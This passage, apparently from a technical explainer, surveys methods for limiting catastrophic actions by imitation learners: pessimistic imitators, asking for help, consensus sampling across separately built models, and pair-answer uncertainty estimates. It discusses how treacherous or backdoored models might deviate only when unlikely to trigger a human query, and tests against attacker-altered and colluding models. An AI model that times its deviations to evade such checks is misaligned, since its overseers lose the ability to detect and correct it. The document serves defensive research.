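Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise, for a human who always acts predictably and has only two actions, 0 and 1. Let δ be a known lower limit on the weight of the true model, and ε an upper limit on the total weight of the treacherous ones. The algorithm discards each model that makes a wrong prediction, then adds up the original weights of the remaining models that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. It acts if all of them agree, or if one side leads by more than ε. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

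log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

At first each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, a question may remove only one model, but at most about ε/δ models are left. If ε is one in a million and δ one in a billion, the total is about 1,000 questions instead of a billion. This method needs fewer questions because it overrules small minorities of models, whereas the pessimistic imitator lets every kept model lower a probability. But the designers have to know ε and δ.

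Christiano accepted the result for predictable humans. For humans whose behaviour varies, he expected the number of questions to be closer to (ε/δ)², or a million in the same example, because a treacherous model could shift probabilities slightly without making a clear mistake. A quantilizer needs human behaviour to vary, so this is the relevant figure.

The remaining disagreement was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a full model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising for the shortest treacherous model to be 100 bits shorter than the shortest honest one. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute what the human would do and also determine when to deviate, and removing the second part would leave a shorter honest model. Christiano replied that part of a program can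 be longer than the whole when written out separately, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. He also pointed out that if Cohen were right, one could use the shortest model without any further safeguard. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

They also disagreed about when treacherous models would act. Cohen expected many of them to act at the same important moments, so that one question would expose several at once. Christiano thought a competent one would avoid acting when the others were likely to trigger a question. Neither had a formal argument, and nobody in the thread offered a way to measure ε/δ for a real class of models.

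Christiano also asked how many questions it would take to keep the chance of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + η of the human's, and suggested at least 1/η. Cohen thought the algorithm could achieve such a limit but hadn't proved it. He gave a 75% chance that the weakness was in his proof rather than in the algorithm.

### Can anyone build it?

The exact method requires a posterior over an enormous class of programs, which nobody can compute. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues knew of no tractable approximation, so they couldn't test their proposal experimentally, and none seems to have appeared since. Christiano had raised a related problem in the forum discussion. Efficient learning methods probably run one model most of the time, so running enough models to find every relevant disagreement could multiply the computation by ε/δ.

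An ensemble is the obvious substitute. Cohen and colleagues say it may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important alternatives in the posterior. The restaurant example shows that this condition is hard to meet. The model that lowered the imitator's estimate from 0.22 to 0.11 had a weight of about one in four million. An ensemble of five random draws from the posterior would include that model about once in 840,000 attempts.

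That model was wrong, so missing it would have done no harm. But a true model can also have a very low weight early on, and the theorem's guarantee holds only because the imitator keeps the true model despite its low weight.

Kosoy suggested in the forum discussion that training networks from different random initializations might produce something like the models with the highest posterior weight. Evan Hubinger, who posts there as evhub, doubted this. He compared ordinary training to a search for the single model with the highest posterior weight, and expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated predictions.

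Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite 2019 experiments by Menda and colleagues that support a looser version of the idea. An imitator was more robust when it handed control to the demonstrator whenever the models in an ensemble disagreed enough. The experiments used environments that restart, so they don't test protection against a disaster that happens only once.

### Asking without a posterior

A system can also decide when to ask for help by checking whether its situation is familiar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take this approach because a Bayesian method requires a prior that includes the truth and a posterior that can be computed. Instead of using a posterior, they assume that if a mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one.

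This is not enough by itself. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, an algorithm can ask less and less often while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

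Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Their algorithm first works out which action it would take by default. It then searches the past situations where unfamiliarity led it to ask for help, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor chose that action. If even this situation is too different from the current one, it asks again.

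The number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The share of steps that require a question eventually falls to zero, but for anything as complex as a written conversation, the guarantee could mean asking at almost every step for a very long time.

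The theory avoids the intractable posterior but still assumes that the truth is in a known class. It also assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, which would leave a quantilizer with no alternatives to select from. Developers could use the method to decide when a situation is too unfamiliar for selection, but it provides no lower bound on the probability of an action, so they would still need another source for L.

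A simpler option is to let a language model judge when it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested this by withholding information that agents needed for their tasks. Leading models passed 75–89% of the tasks with complete information but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Training a 32-billion-parameter model improved both its judgement and its results. The evidence is indirect, because the agents lacked facts about their tasks, rather than knowledge of how often people take an action, but it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a model's own judgement of when to ask.

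The pessimistic imitator also assumes that a human is always there to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses agents that share a person's limited attention and can search for missing information themselves. When a task is held up only by missing information, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then submit a question, and perhaps keep searching until the person is free. The pessimistic imitator makes no such trade-off and asks with probability 1 − Z, regardless of whether the models disagree about a restaurant's vegetarian menu or about an action that could crash a market.

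## Sampling only where separately built models agree

Nobody can compute the posterior that the pessimistic imitator needs, and models in an ensemble built from one learner can all make the same mistake. Developers could instead gather imitators that different teams built from different data, and allow an action only as often as several of them would produce it. Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for such groups of models. It assumes that some of the models are safe, but nobody has to know which.

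### The procedure and its bounds

The designers have k models. They choose s, the number they are willing to assume are safe, and R, the number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an action from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to this action.
3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and return the action with that probability. Otherwise, throw it away.

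If all R attempts fail, the system abstains.

This is thinning with a particular lower bound. L(a) is the mean of the s smallest probabilities for a, and the mean of all k takes the place of P(a). Each attempt therefore returns a with probability L(a), and returns something with probability Z, the sum of L(a) over all actions. The attempts are independent, so the chance of abstaining is

(1 − Z)^R.

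The chance that the system returns a is [1 − (1 − Z)^R] × L(a)/Z. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which can't exceed R times the chance for a single attempt, or RZ. This gives

probability of returning a ≤ R × L(a).

For each action, the mean of the s smallest probabilities is at most the mean over any s models, including the s safest. Summing this inequality over a set of harmful actions gives the main theorem of Kalai and colleagues, that the chance of harm is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. Like the quantilizer's guarantee, this bound holds whichever actions are harmful. The factor also can't exceed 1/Z, however large R is, because the chance of success is at most one.

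The theorem allows the system to abstain every time, and it will if the models have nothing in common. Kalai and colleagues bound the probability of abstaining only when a majority of the models are safe and the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all actions, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, the second-lowest probability for any action is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, so Z is at least half the safe models' overlap. If that overlap is 0.2, the probability that the system abstains after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, which is below 5% when R is 29.

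### Three imitators, one of them wrong about X

Suppose three teams have built imitators for the five-action example. Imitator 3 is the original P, which gives the harmful action X a probability of 0.01. The other two are slightly wrong about everything and overestimate X by factors of 2 and 4. The designers set s = 2.

| Action | Imitator 1 | Imitator 2 | Imitator 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest, L | Chance of keeping a draw |
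|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.593 | 0.580 | 98% |
| B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.290 | 97% |
| C | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.08 | 0.083 | 0.0775 | 93% |
| D | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.0175 | 88% |
| X | 0.000002 | 0.000004 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000003 | 0.09% |

Z is 0.965, so with three attempts the system abstains about once in 23,000 choices. It returns X about three times in a million choices. People choose X once in a million, and a system that samples from the plain average of the three imitators returns it once in 300.

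The result depends on s. If imitator 2 also gave X a probability of 0.01, the mean of the two smallest probabilities would be 0.005, and most of the protection would be gone. Setting s = 1, which uses the minimum, would keep L(X) at 0.000002, but a probability of zero from imitator 2 would then rule out D. With s = 2, that same zero would leave L(D) at 0.01, half of imitator 3's estimate.

### Adding a utility score

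Consensus sampling returns the first action that passes. To act as a quantilizer, the selector can instead make all R attempts and return the highest-scoring action that passes. This is best-of-N sampling after thinning, with N = R, so the bound is still R × L(a) and the chance of abstaining is still (1 − Z)^R.

Selection does not increase the bound, because the bound already allows for a hostile choice. Kalai and colleagues show that one could produce the same output by drawing R samples from the safe models alone and letting the other models affect only which sample to return, or whether to abstain. Even in the worst case, the other models therefore have no more influence than a utility function used to select among R safe samples.

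In practice, selecting the highest-scoring action that passes raises the risk. In the example with R = 50, the first action to pass is X about 0.0003% of the time. Selecting by score raises this to about 0.015%, because X has the highest score and is chosen whenever it passes. If the system starts again each time it abstains, the bound also has to be divided by its chance of answering on each attempt.

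An exact quantilizer fills its pool with L from the top of the ranking until the total reaches q. If Z is at least q, then for any cost function that is never negative,

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average expected cost of plain sampling from the s safest imitators.

Unlike the earlier bounds, this one doesn't involve the human distribution H. To bound Q in terms of H, developers need an assumption about the safe imitators. If these overestimate the probability of action a by a factor of r on average, then Q(a) ≤ (r/q) × H(a). This bound doesn't depend on imitator 3's large error, but it still depends on the small errors of the others, and r is 3 for X.

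At q = 0.02, this selector picks D 87.5% of the time, C 12.5% and X 0.015%. Its average true value is 9.60, compared with 9.95 over H and −158 over the plain average of the three imitators. With s = 1, its average true value would be 9.40.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random 64-bit strings. One safe source made every string equally likely, and another set each bit to 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source fixed m of the bits to a secret pattern, and the researchers counted any string with that pattern as unsafe. They tried patterns of 1 to 16 bits and up to five attempts, with 20,000 trials for each combination. Longer patterns led to fewer unsafe outputs, and more attempts led to less abstention, as the theory predicts.

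The set-up implies the approximate sizes of these effects. For an 8-bit pattern, sampling from the average of the three sources gives an unsafe string about 34% of the time, compared with about 0.8% for consensus sampling with five attempts. For a one-bit pattern, a single attempt still returns an unsafe string about half the time, because the safe sources also produce such strings half the time. For long patterns, the system abstains about 56% of the time with one attempt and 6% with five.

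The other experiment used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 short prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator, and the third was a version altered to serve an attacker. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no unsafe images. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

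The test was easy, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The altered source gave its own image a probability of one, while the generator gave that image a probability near zero. Z is therefore one half, and the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The measurements fit these predictions. The experiment didn't test whether safe models from separate teams overlap enough to be useful.

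### How much separately trained models overlap

The copyright method of Vyas and colleagues, which uses the smaller of two models' probabilities, corresponds to consensus sampling with s = 1. Z is then one minus the total variation distance between the models. If a work can appear in up to m training items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts and train a model on each, so at least one model was trained without it. Developers of imitators could guard against freak demonstrations in the same way. If a harmful act appears in two demonstrations, at least one of three imitators trained on separate parts of the data was trained without it.

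They also tried the geometric mean of the two probabilities. This table gives their results for models of web text, where the cost is the average of their bound on the log-ratio between the combined model and a safe one:

| Measure | 350 million parameters | 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original models | 3.20 | 3.87 |
| Loss with the minimum | 3.16 | 3.78 |
| Loss with the geometric mean | 3.13 | 3.70 |
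| Cost of the minimum, bits per token | 0.228 | 0.508 |
| Cost of the geometric mean, bits per token | 0.058 | 0.166 |

Both combinations predicted text slightly better than the original models, so restricting the output to what the models agreed on did not hurt performance on the usual measure. The geometric mean seems much less demanding, but its guarantee covers only the average log-ratio, which is too weak for a quantilizer. If one imitator gives X a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it one in a million, the geometric mean is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high if the second is right.

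Models overlap more when the possible answers are few. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models from different families gave the same answer to 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and 99.5% of these unanimous answers were correct. On the harder AIME-2024 contest, they were unanimous on only 33% of the problems. This is indirect evidence of overlap, since the study counted matching answers and did not compare probabilities. Agreement was less reliable on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where only 77% and 70% of the unanimous answers were correct because the models shared errors.

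Developers can increase overlap on purpose. Vyas and colleagues trained their image models with the same random noise to make them more alike. Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for one small model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful, then sampling from the small model. Both methods have drawbacks for a quantilizer. Identical imitators have a Z of 1 and never abstain, but comparing them reveals none of their overestimates. If a small imitator writes all the actions, its errors about human behaviour will affect every one of them.

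### Combining whole texts

The bits in the table are per token, and Vyas and colleagues combined their models one token at a time. This gives a different result from combining the probabilities of whole texts. For example, suppose two imitators write two-word plans, and each begins with "open" half the time and "wait" the other half. After "wait", both always write "ask". After "open", one writes "read" 99% of the time and "delete" 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse.

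For whole plans, the smaller probability is 0.5 for "wait, ask" and 0.005 for each of the others. Rescaling these numbers to add up to one gives "open, delete" a probability of about 1%. A system that instead takes the smaller probability and rescales after every word will choose "open" half the time. The imitators disagree only about the next word, when the system has already committed to "open". The smaller probability is then 0.01 for both continuations, and rescaling raises each to 0.5, so the system produces "open, delete" 25% of the time.

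Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same effect in GPT-2, an early language model. They multiplied its probabilities under two prompts, one about a favourite physicist and one about a favourite author, to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to vague endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Scores from a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores.

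Sequential Monte Carlo, an established statistical method, can sample approximately from the whole-text combination. The system writes many drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. After every word, it multiplies each draft's weight by the amount of probability on which the models agree. In the two-word example, this is 1 after "wait" and 0.02 after "open". When the weights become too uneven, the system draws a new set from the existing drafts in proportion to their weights, so copies of drafts that began with "wait" replace almost all those that began with "open". The result approaches the exact combination as the number of drafts grows.

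When Chan and colleagues tested a task of writing structured data, using ten drafts took about 4.7 seconds per example, compared with 2 seconds for token-by-token combination and 0.3 seconds for one model. Sampling takes much longer when the models divide text into tokens differently, as separately built models often do, because the system then has to work byte by byte. This took 76 to 155 seconds.

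For a quantilizer, the method reduces the computation needed to find texts on which the imitators agree, but it doesn't make them agree more often. When Z is tiny, it may find an acceptable text much sooner than thinning would, but the guarantee for that text is still weaker by the factor 1/Z. The method also gives an unbiased estimate of Z, which a developer could use to decide when to abstain. The overlap for whole texts is at least as large as the product of the token-by-token figures, so the earlier estimate of one in 7 million for 100 tokens may be too low. Vyas and colleagues suggested measuring overlap on whole strings but left this to others.

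### Answering every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The new algorithm starts the same way as consensus sampling but keeps the rejected candidates. If all R attempts fail, it takes up to s candidates that came closest to passing, sums the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave each one, and returns the candidate with the highest total.

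The risk bound gains a term:

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something harmful, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is below one. The paper argues that the new term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z is reasonably large, but R also multiplies the other term. If Z is one in 7 million, it would take about 32 million attempts to bring the chance of using the fallback below 1%.

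The paper tested both methods in simulations with 8,000 repetitions. The safe models' probabilities came from three Qwen language models, and the unsafe models used altered versions of them. The paper reports how often the answer came from a safe model and how often the system abstained. The last column below shows the remaining cases.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
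|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half the models unsafe | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper presents this as a roughly fivefold improvement in safety, which is fair only if abstaining is as bad as giving an unsafe answer. The new method gives many more answers from safe models, and these make up a larger share of its answers. But the number of answers from unsafe models also rises in all three settings and roughly doubles in two of them. The measure is also rough, because an unsafe model can propose an ordinary answer that the safe models would also have given.

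The fallback rule in Reliable Consensus Sampling suits a quantilizer poorly because it can favour an overestimate. With three imitators and s = 2, it returns the candidate that received the highest probability from any single imitator. In the image experiment of Kalai and colleagues, the altered source gave its own image a probability of one. With two attempts, consensus sampling should abstain in that experiment 25% of the time, while Reliable Consensus Sampling would instead return an unsafe image about 22% of the time. The rule protects against unsafe models that veto good answers, but a quantilizer needs protection from imitators that give bad actions too much probability. After R failed attempts, it is safer to ask a person, if one is available.

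The paper also describes a way to learn from mistakes. If someone later judges an answer unsafe, then for similar requests the system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, about 90% of the models this rule removed were unsafe. The rule might help with frequent minor harms, but for a rare disaster the correction would come too late.

### When only one model is right

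Kalai and colleagues admit that their method can discard unique or better outputs. They consider this loss unavoidable, because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. They write that it looked like the most elegant option at the time but later turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

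No method that knows only the models' probabilities and the number of safe models can abstain less often than consensus sampling without a higher worst-case risk. The proof of this considers the worst case over which models are safe, so a developer who has good reason to trust one imitator more than the others has extra information and could do better.

Chan and colleagues tested how requiring agreement affects accuracy by running one model with two different prompts and sampling in proportion to the smaller of the two probabilities. On school mathematics problems, Phi-4 was right 15% of the time with one prompt and 5% with the other, while the combination was right 28% of the time. But Qwen2.5 was right 85% of the time with its better prompt and 67% with the other, and the combination reached only 79%. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining helps most when both prompted versions are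 partly right about the same problem. Abstaining can also reduce the number of correct answers. On AIME-2024, the panel in *LLMs as a Jury* answered 70% of the problems correctly when it answered all of them. Abstaining unless the models were unanimous would have lost more than half of those correct answers.

For imitators, the one correct model might be the only one whose training data included a particular kind of expert. Suppose people take some useful but unusual action 2% of the time. One imitator gives it a probability of 0.02, and the other two, whose training data had no examples of it, give it 0.0001. With s = 2, L is 0.0001, and the quantilizer will hardly ever choose the action. The three probabilities look much like those for X, where one imitator gives 0.01 and the others almost nothing. The developers can't tell from the probabilities alone that the high estimate is right here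 and wrong for X, so they need new evidence of what people do.

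## Estimating the imitator's error from repeated human answers

Records of human behaviour usually contain one action per situation. Without further assumptions, no number of such records is enough to tell how much of an imitator's uncertainty is ignorance and how much is real variation in what people do. We can estimate this, at least on average, by putting each situation to two people independently.

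### What a single answer leaves open

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and estimates a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Scans like this one may all be ambiguous, with doctors disagreeing about each of them, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which is which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the records look the same in both cases. With two doctors' opinions per scan, the doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

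Rare actions raise the same problem. Suppose an imitator gives an action a probability of 1% in each of 10,000 situations. If people take the action 1% of the time in every situation, the imitator is right everywhere. But if everyone takes it in 100 of the situations and nobody does in the other 9,900, the imitator gives a probability of 1% to something nobody would do in 99% of the situations. With one person's answer per situation, the action appears about 100 times in either case. With answers from two people, both choose it in about one situation in the first case and in 100 in the second.

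Barber proved in 2020 that no statistical method can avoid this problem without assumptions. Suppose each situation has a single yes-or-no answer, and an interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability 95% of the time, whatever the truth is. That interval must also contain the answer, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. For an action that people take 1% of the time, the answer is nearly always 0, so the interval has to reach down to zero in at least 94% of situations, which makes its lower bound useless for rare actions. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) similarly concludes that, for numerical outcomes, a model trained on one outcome per input can estimate the total uncertainty but can't divide it into its two parts.

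Using an ensemble assumes that its members will disagree where they are wrong. This fails if they all underfit, meaning that they all miss the pattern in the data. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained eight networks on an artificial problem with one input number and a yes-or-no answer. The true probability of "yes" rose and fell rapidly over one range of inputs and slowly elsewhere. All eight networks missed the rapid changes in nearly the same way, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low where its error was large. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that assumes in advance how quickly the probability can change, had the same problem.

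### Predicting one answer after seeing another

Johnson and colleagues compare their method to catching a student who copies. A student who already knows the material gains nothing from a neighbour's paper, so the amount of copying reveals how much the student doesn't know. The method has three steps:

1. Collect two independent human answers for each situation.
2. Train one model to predict the first answer from the situation, and the second from the situation and the first answer.
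3. For each candidate y, compute p(y), its probability as the first answer, and p(y|y), its probability as the second answer when the first was also y.

If the model has learned the human distribution, seeing the first answer does not change its prediction for the second, so p(y|y) equals p(y). Otherwise, one person choosing y is evidence that the next person would too, so p(y|y) is higher. Checking a new candidate requires scoring it twice but no further human answers.

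The difference between the two probabilities gives the size of the error. Consider all the situations that the model treats alike, and let h be the true human probability of y, which may differ from one to the next. If the model is calibrated, p(y) is the average of h. Two people who answer independently both choose y with probability h², so the model's probability for that pair is the average of h². The variance of h is therefore

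average of h² − (average of h)² = p(y) × p(y|y) − p(y)² = p(y) × [p(y|y) − p(y)].

A model is *second-order calibrated* if, among situations it treats alike, the true probabilities have the mean and variance it predicts. (The full definition also covers how the probabilities of different answers vary together.) Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one such pair model. Ordinary training to minimize log loss on pairs therefore rewards a model for estimating its own error correctly.

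### From the variance to a lower bound

Suppose p(y) is 0.01. If seeing y raises the prediction to 0.5, the variance is 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049 and the standard deviation is 0.07. Subtracting even one standard deviation from p(y) gives a negative number, so the lower bound is zero. The prediction would rise this much if people chose y half the time in 2% of situations and never in the rest. If seeing y raises the prediction only to 0.011, the standard deviation is 0.0032, and subtracting it leaves a lower bound of 0.0068.

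The true probabilities need not follow a normal distribution, so the usual tables don't say how often this bound will be too high. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution: the chance that a quantity falls at least k standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). At k = 1 this is 50%, so 0.0068 could be too high in up to half of the situations. For a failure rate of at most β, the bound has to be

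L(y) = p(y) − √(1/β − 1) × standard deviation,

or zero if this is negative. Johnson and colleagues prove this result for calibrated pair models. With p(y) = 0.01 it gives:

| Prediction after seeing y | Standard deviation | L at β = 50% | L at β = 10% | L at β = 5% | L at β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.0070 | 0.0056 | 0.00005 |
| 0.011 | 0.0032 | 0.0068 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
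| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the selector uses L for thinning, it keeps about 5% of draws of y in the second row at β = 10%.

Rearranging the formula shows that L is above zero only if p(y|y) is less than p(y)/(1 − β). At β = 5%, this means that seeing one person choose y must raise the prediction by less than about 5% of its original value. Developers may want a much lower failure rate, because an action like X does far more harm than one like D does good. At β = 0.01%, the limit falls to 0.01%, so this bound would rule out nearly every rare action, good or bad.

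### Rejecting answers that people might never give

A selector can also use the two probabilities without calculating L. Johnson and colleagues define the model's confidence in y as

C(y) = p(y) / p(y|y).

By Cantelli's inequality, the share of situations in which people would never choose y, among those the model treats alike, is at most 1 − C. This limit is 98% when the prediction rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and 9% when it rises from 0.01 to 0.011. The 98% limit is reached if people choose y half the time in 2% of the situations and never in the rest. Both limits stay almost the same if "never" is replaced with "at most once in a million".

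The paper calls a response that people would never give a statistical hallucination. The term covers unsafe actions that demonstrators always avoid as well as false statements. Three selection procedures keep the rate of such responses at or below β when the model is calibrated:

- Generate a response in the usual way, and decline to answer if 1 − C is above β.
- Keep generating until a response has 1 − C below β.
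- Return the most probable response with 1 − C below β, or abstain if there is none.

These are threshold rules, so a response that passes keeps its full probability under the imitator.

### Images, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The results are all indirect evidence for quantilizers, because no separate utility score biased the selection towards overestimated answers.

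The first experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people with one of ten categories. With so many labels per image, the researchers could compare each model's predicted squared error with its actual squared error. In a harder version, they split each category into three at random and scrambled the centre of every image. The baselines received the same two labels per image as separate examples, so the pair models had no extra data. The table's figures are summed over categories and averaged over eight training runs.

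| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, treating all variation as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning (predicts a distribution over probabilities) | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP (approximates a Gaussian process) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
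| Epinet (varies its predictions using a random input) | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its members' predictions differed no more than before. The pair models' estimates rose with their errors, and the models were about as accurate as comparable networks on the original images. These averages could hide errors that cancel out, so the researchers also compared predicted and actual errors in 100 groups of predictions. The average gap was 0.009 for the better pair model and 0.039 for the best baseline, the ensemble. In the harder version, the gap was 0.011 for the better pair model and 0.089 for the best baseline, Epinet.

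In the second task, a small language model answered requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct answers were randomly chosen true statements, for example that the digit is even or how to spell it. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned those and had to guess the later ones. For digit 236, which it had learned, it gave "That's eight" a probability of 0.057 as a first answer and 0.055 after seeing that same answer, so its confidence was about 1. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, it gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.0022 at first and 0.024 after seeing that same answer, so its confidence was 0.09. Even 0.024 is low, because there are many ways to state the truth. The first probability was about 11 times lower because the model had not learned the digit.

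The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually a little below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Filtering by confidence let through more answers, with fewer falsehoods among them, than filtering by probability or by how many other samples had the same meaning.

But some statements had a confidence above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The model once generated the statement that digit 236 "is spelled with 8 letters", which mixes up the digit with the length of its name. Its probability was 0.00013 as a first answer and far lower as a second, so its confidence was about 15,000. A filter that only rejected low confidence would have kept it, and the strictest filters of this kind kept almost only such errors. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting any answer whose confidence is far from 1 in either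 direction. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, which matters for a quantilizer because the errors were improbable outputs that people would never produce.

In the third task, the closest to choosing actions, an agent had to cross a grid with a partly unsafe frozen lake in the middle. Crossing the centre of the lake earned 20 points, and walking round it earned 19. The demonstrators were computed policies that always had the location of the unsafe patch, but the imitator was given it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation crossed the lake at random, while the selector, which accepted only paths with a confidence within 0.05 of 1, kept to the paths around the lake. When the patch was visible, the selector's most likely path crossed the lake, although the strict threshold also rejected some safe paths.

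The largest model in these tests had 85 million parameters. Johnson and colleagues expected the method to work for much larger ones but left this to future work.

### More than two answers

Two answers per situation determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that, without further assumptions, k answers determine only the first k moments, which are the averages of h, h², ..., hᵏ. In Ahdritz and colleagues' theory, which covers any number of answers, a model predicts a distribution of possible human probabilities. It is *higher-order calibrated* if the true probabilities follow this distribution across the situations that receive the same prediction. With k answers per situation, developers can achieve and check an approximation called kth-order calibration.

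Using more moments can give a less severe lower bound. In the first row of the earlier table, the standard deviation is 0.001. If the true probabilities are normally distributed, two moments give L = 0.00005 at a failure rate of 1%. A bound from Ahdritz and colleagues that uses the fourth moment gives 0.0058, because it subtracts about 4.2 standard deviations instead of 9.9. But developers would have to estimate the fourth moment accurately, and here it is about 3 × 10⁻¹².

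Full higher-order calibration needs many more answers. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of answers per situation. For a yes-or-no question, reducing it to 0.01 would take 10,000 answers per situation. The number of possible results also grows quickly with k. With ten possible actions, two answers have 55 possible results, ignoring order, and ten answers have 92,378. Asking separately whether a person would take each candidate action reduces the number of possible results to k + 1 per candidate.

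Developers can apply this approach to an existing model. Ahdritz and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary single labels, sorted its predictions into 100 groups, and used repeated labels from half of CIFAR-10H to estimate how human opinion varied within each group. On the other half, their estimates of real human disagreement improved as they used more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to real disagreement were mainly unusual views and close crops, which people found easy to identify.

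### Costs and conditions

Repeated answers are expensive to collect, especially for rare actions. If each person takes an action with probability 0.01, both people in a pair take it about once in 10,000 pairs. To measure that rate to within about 5%, developers would need about 400 such coincidences, or 4 million pairs. A network may need fewer because it can learn from similar actions and situations, but developers then have to trust it to generalize correctly. Some situations also can't be repeated. Two traders can say what they would do on a given day in the market, but they might have acted differently with real money.

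The two answers must also be independent. If both come from the same person, that person's habits will make them match, and the model may overestimate its own error. The lower bound is then too low, which reduces utility but is safe. Anything that both demonstrators know counts as part of the situation, even if the imitator can't observe it. This is how the method detected the hidden patch in the lake.

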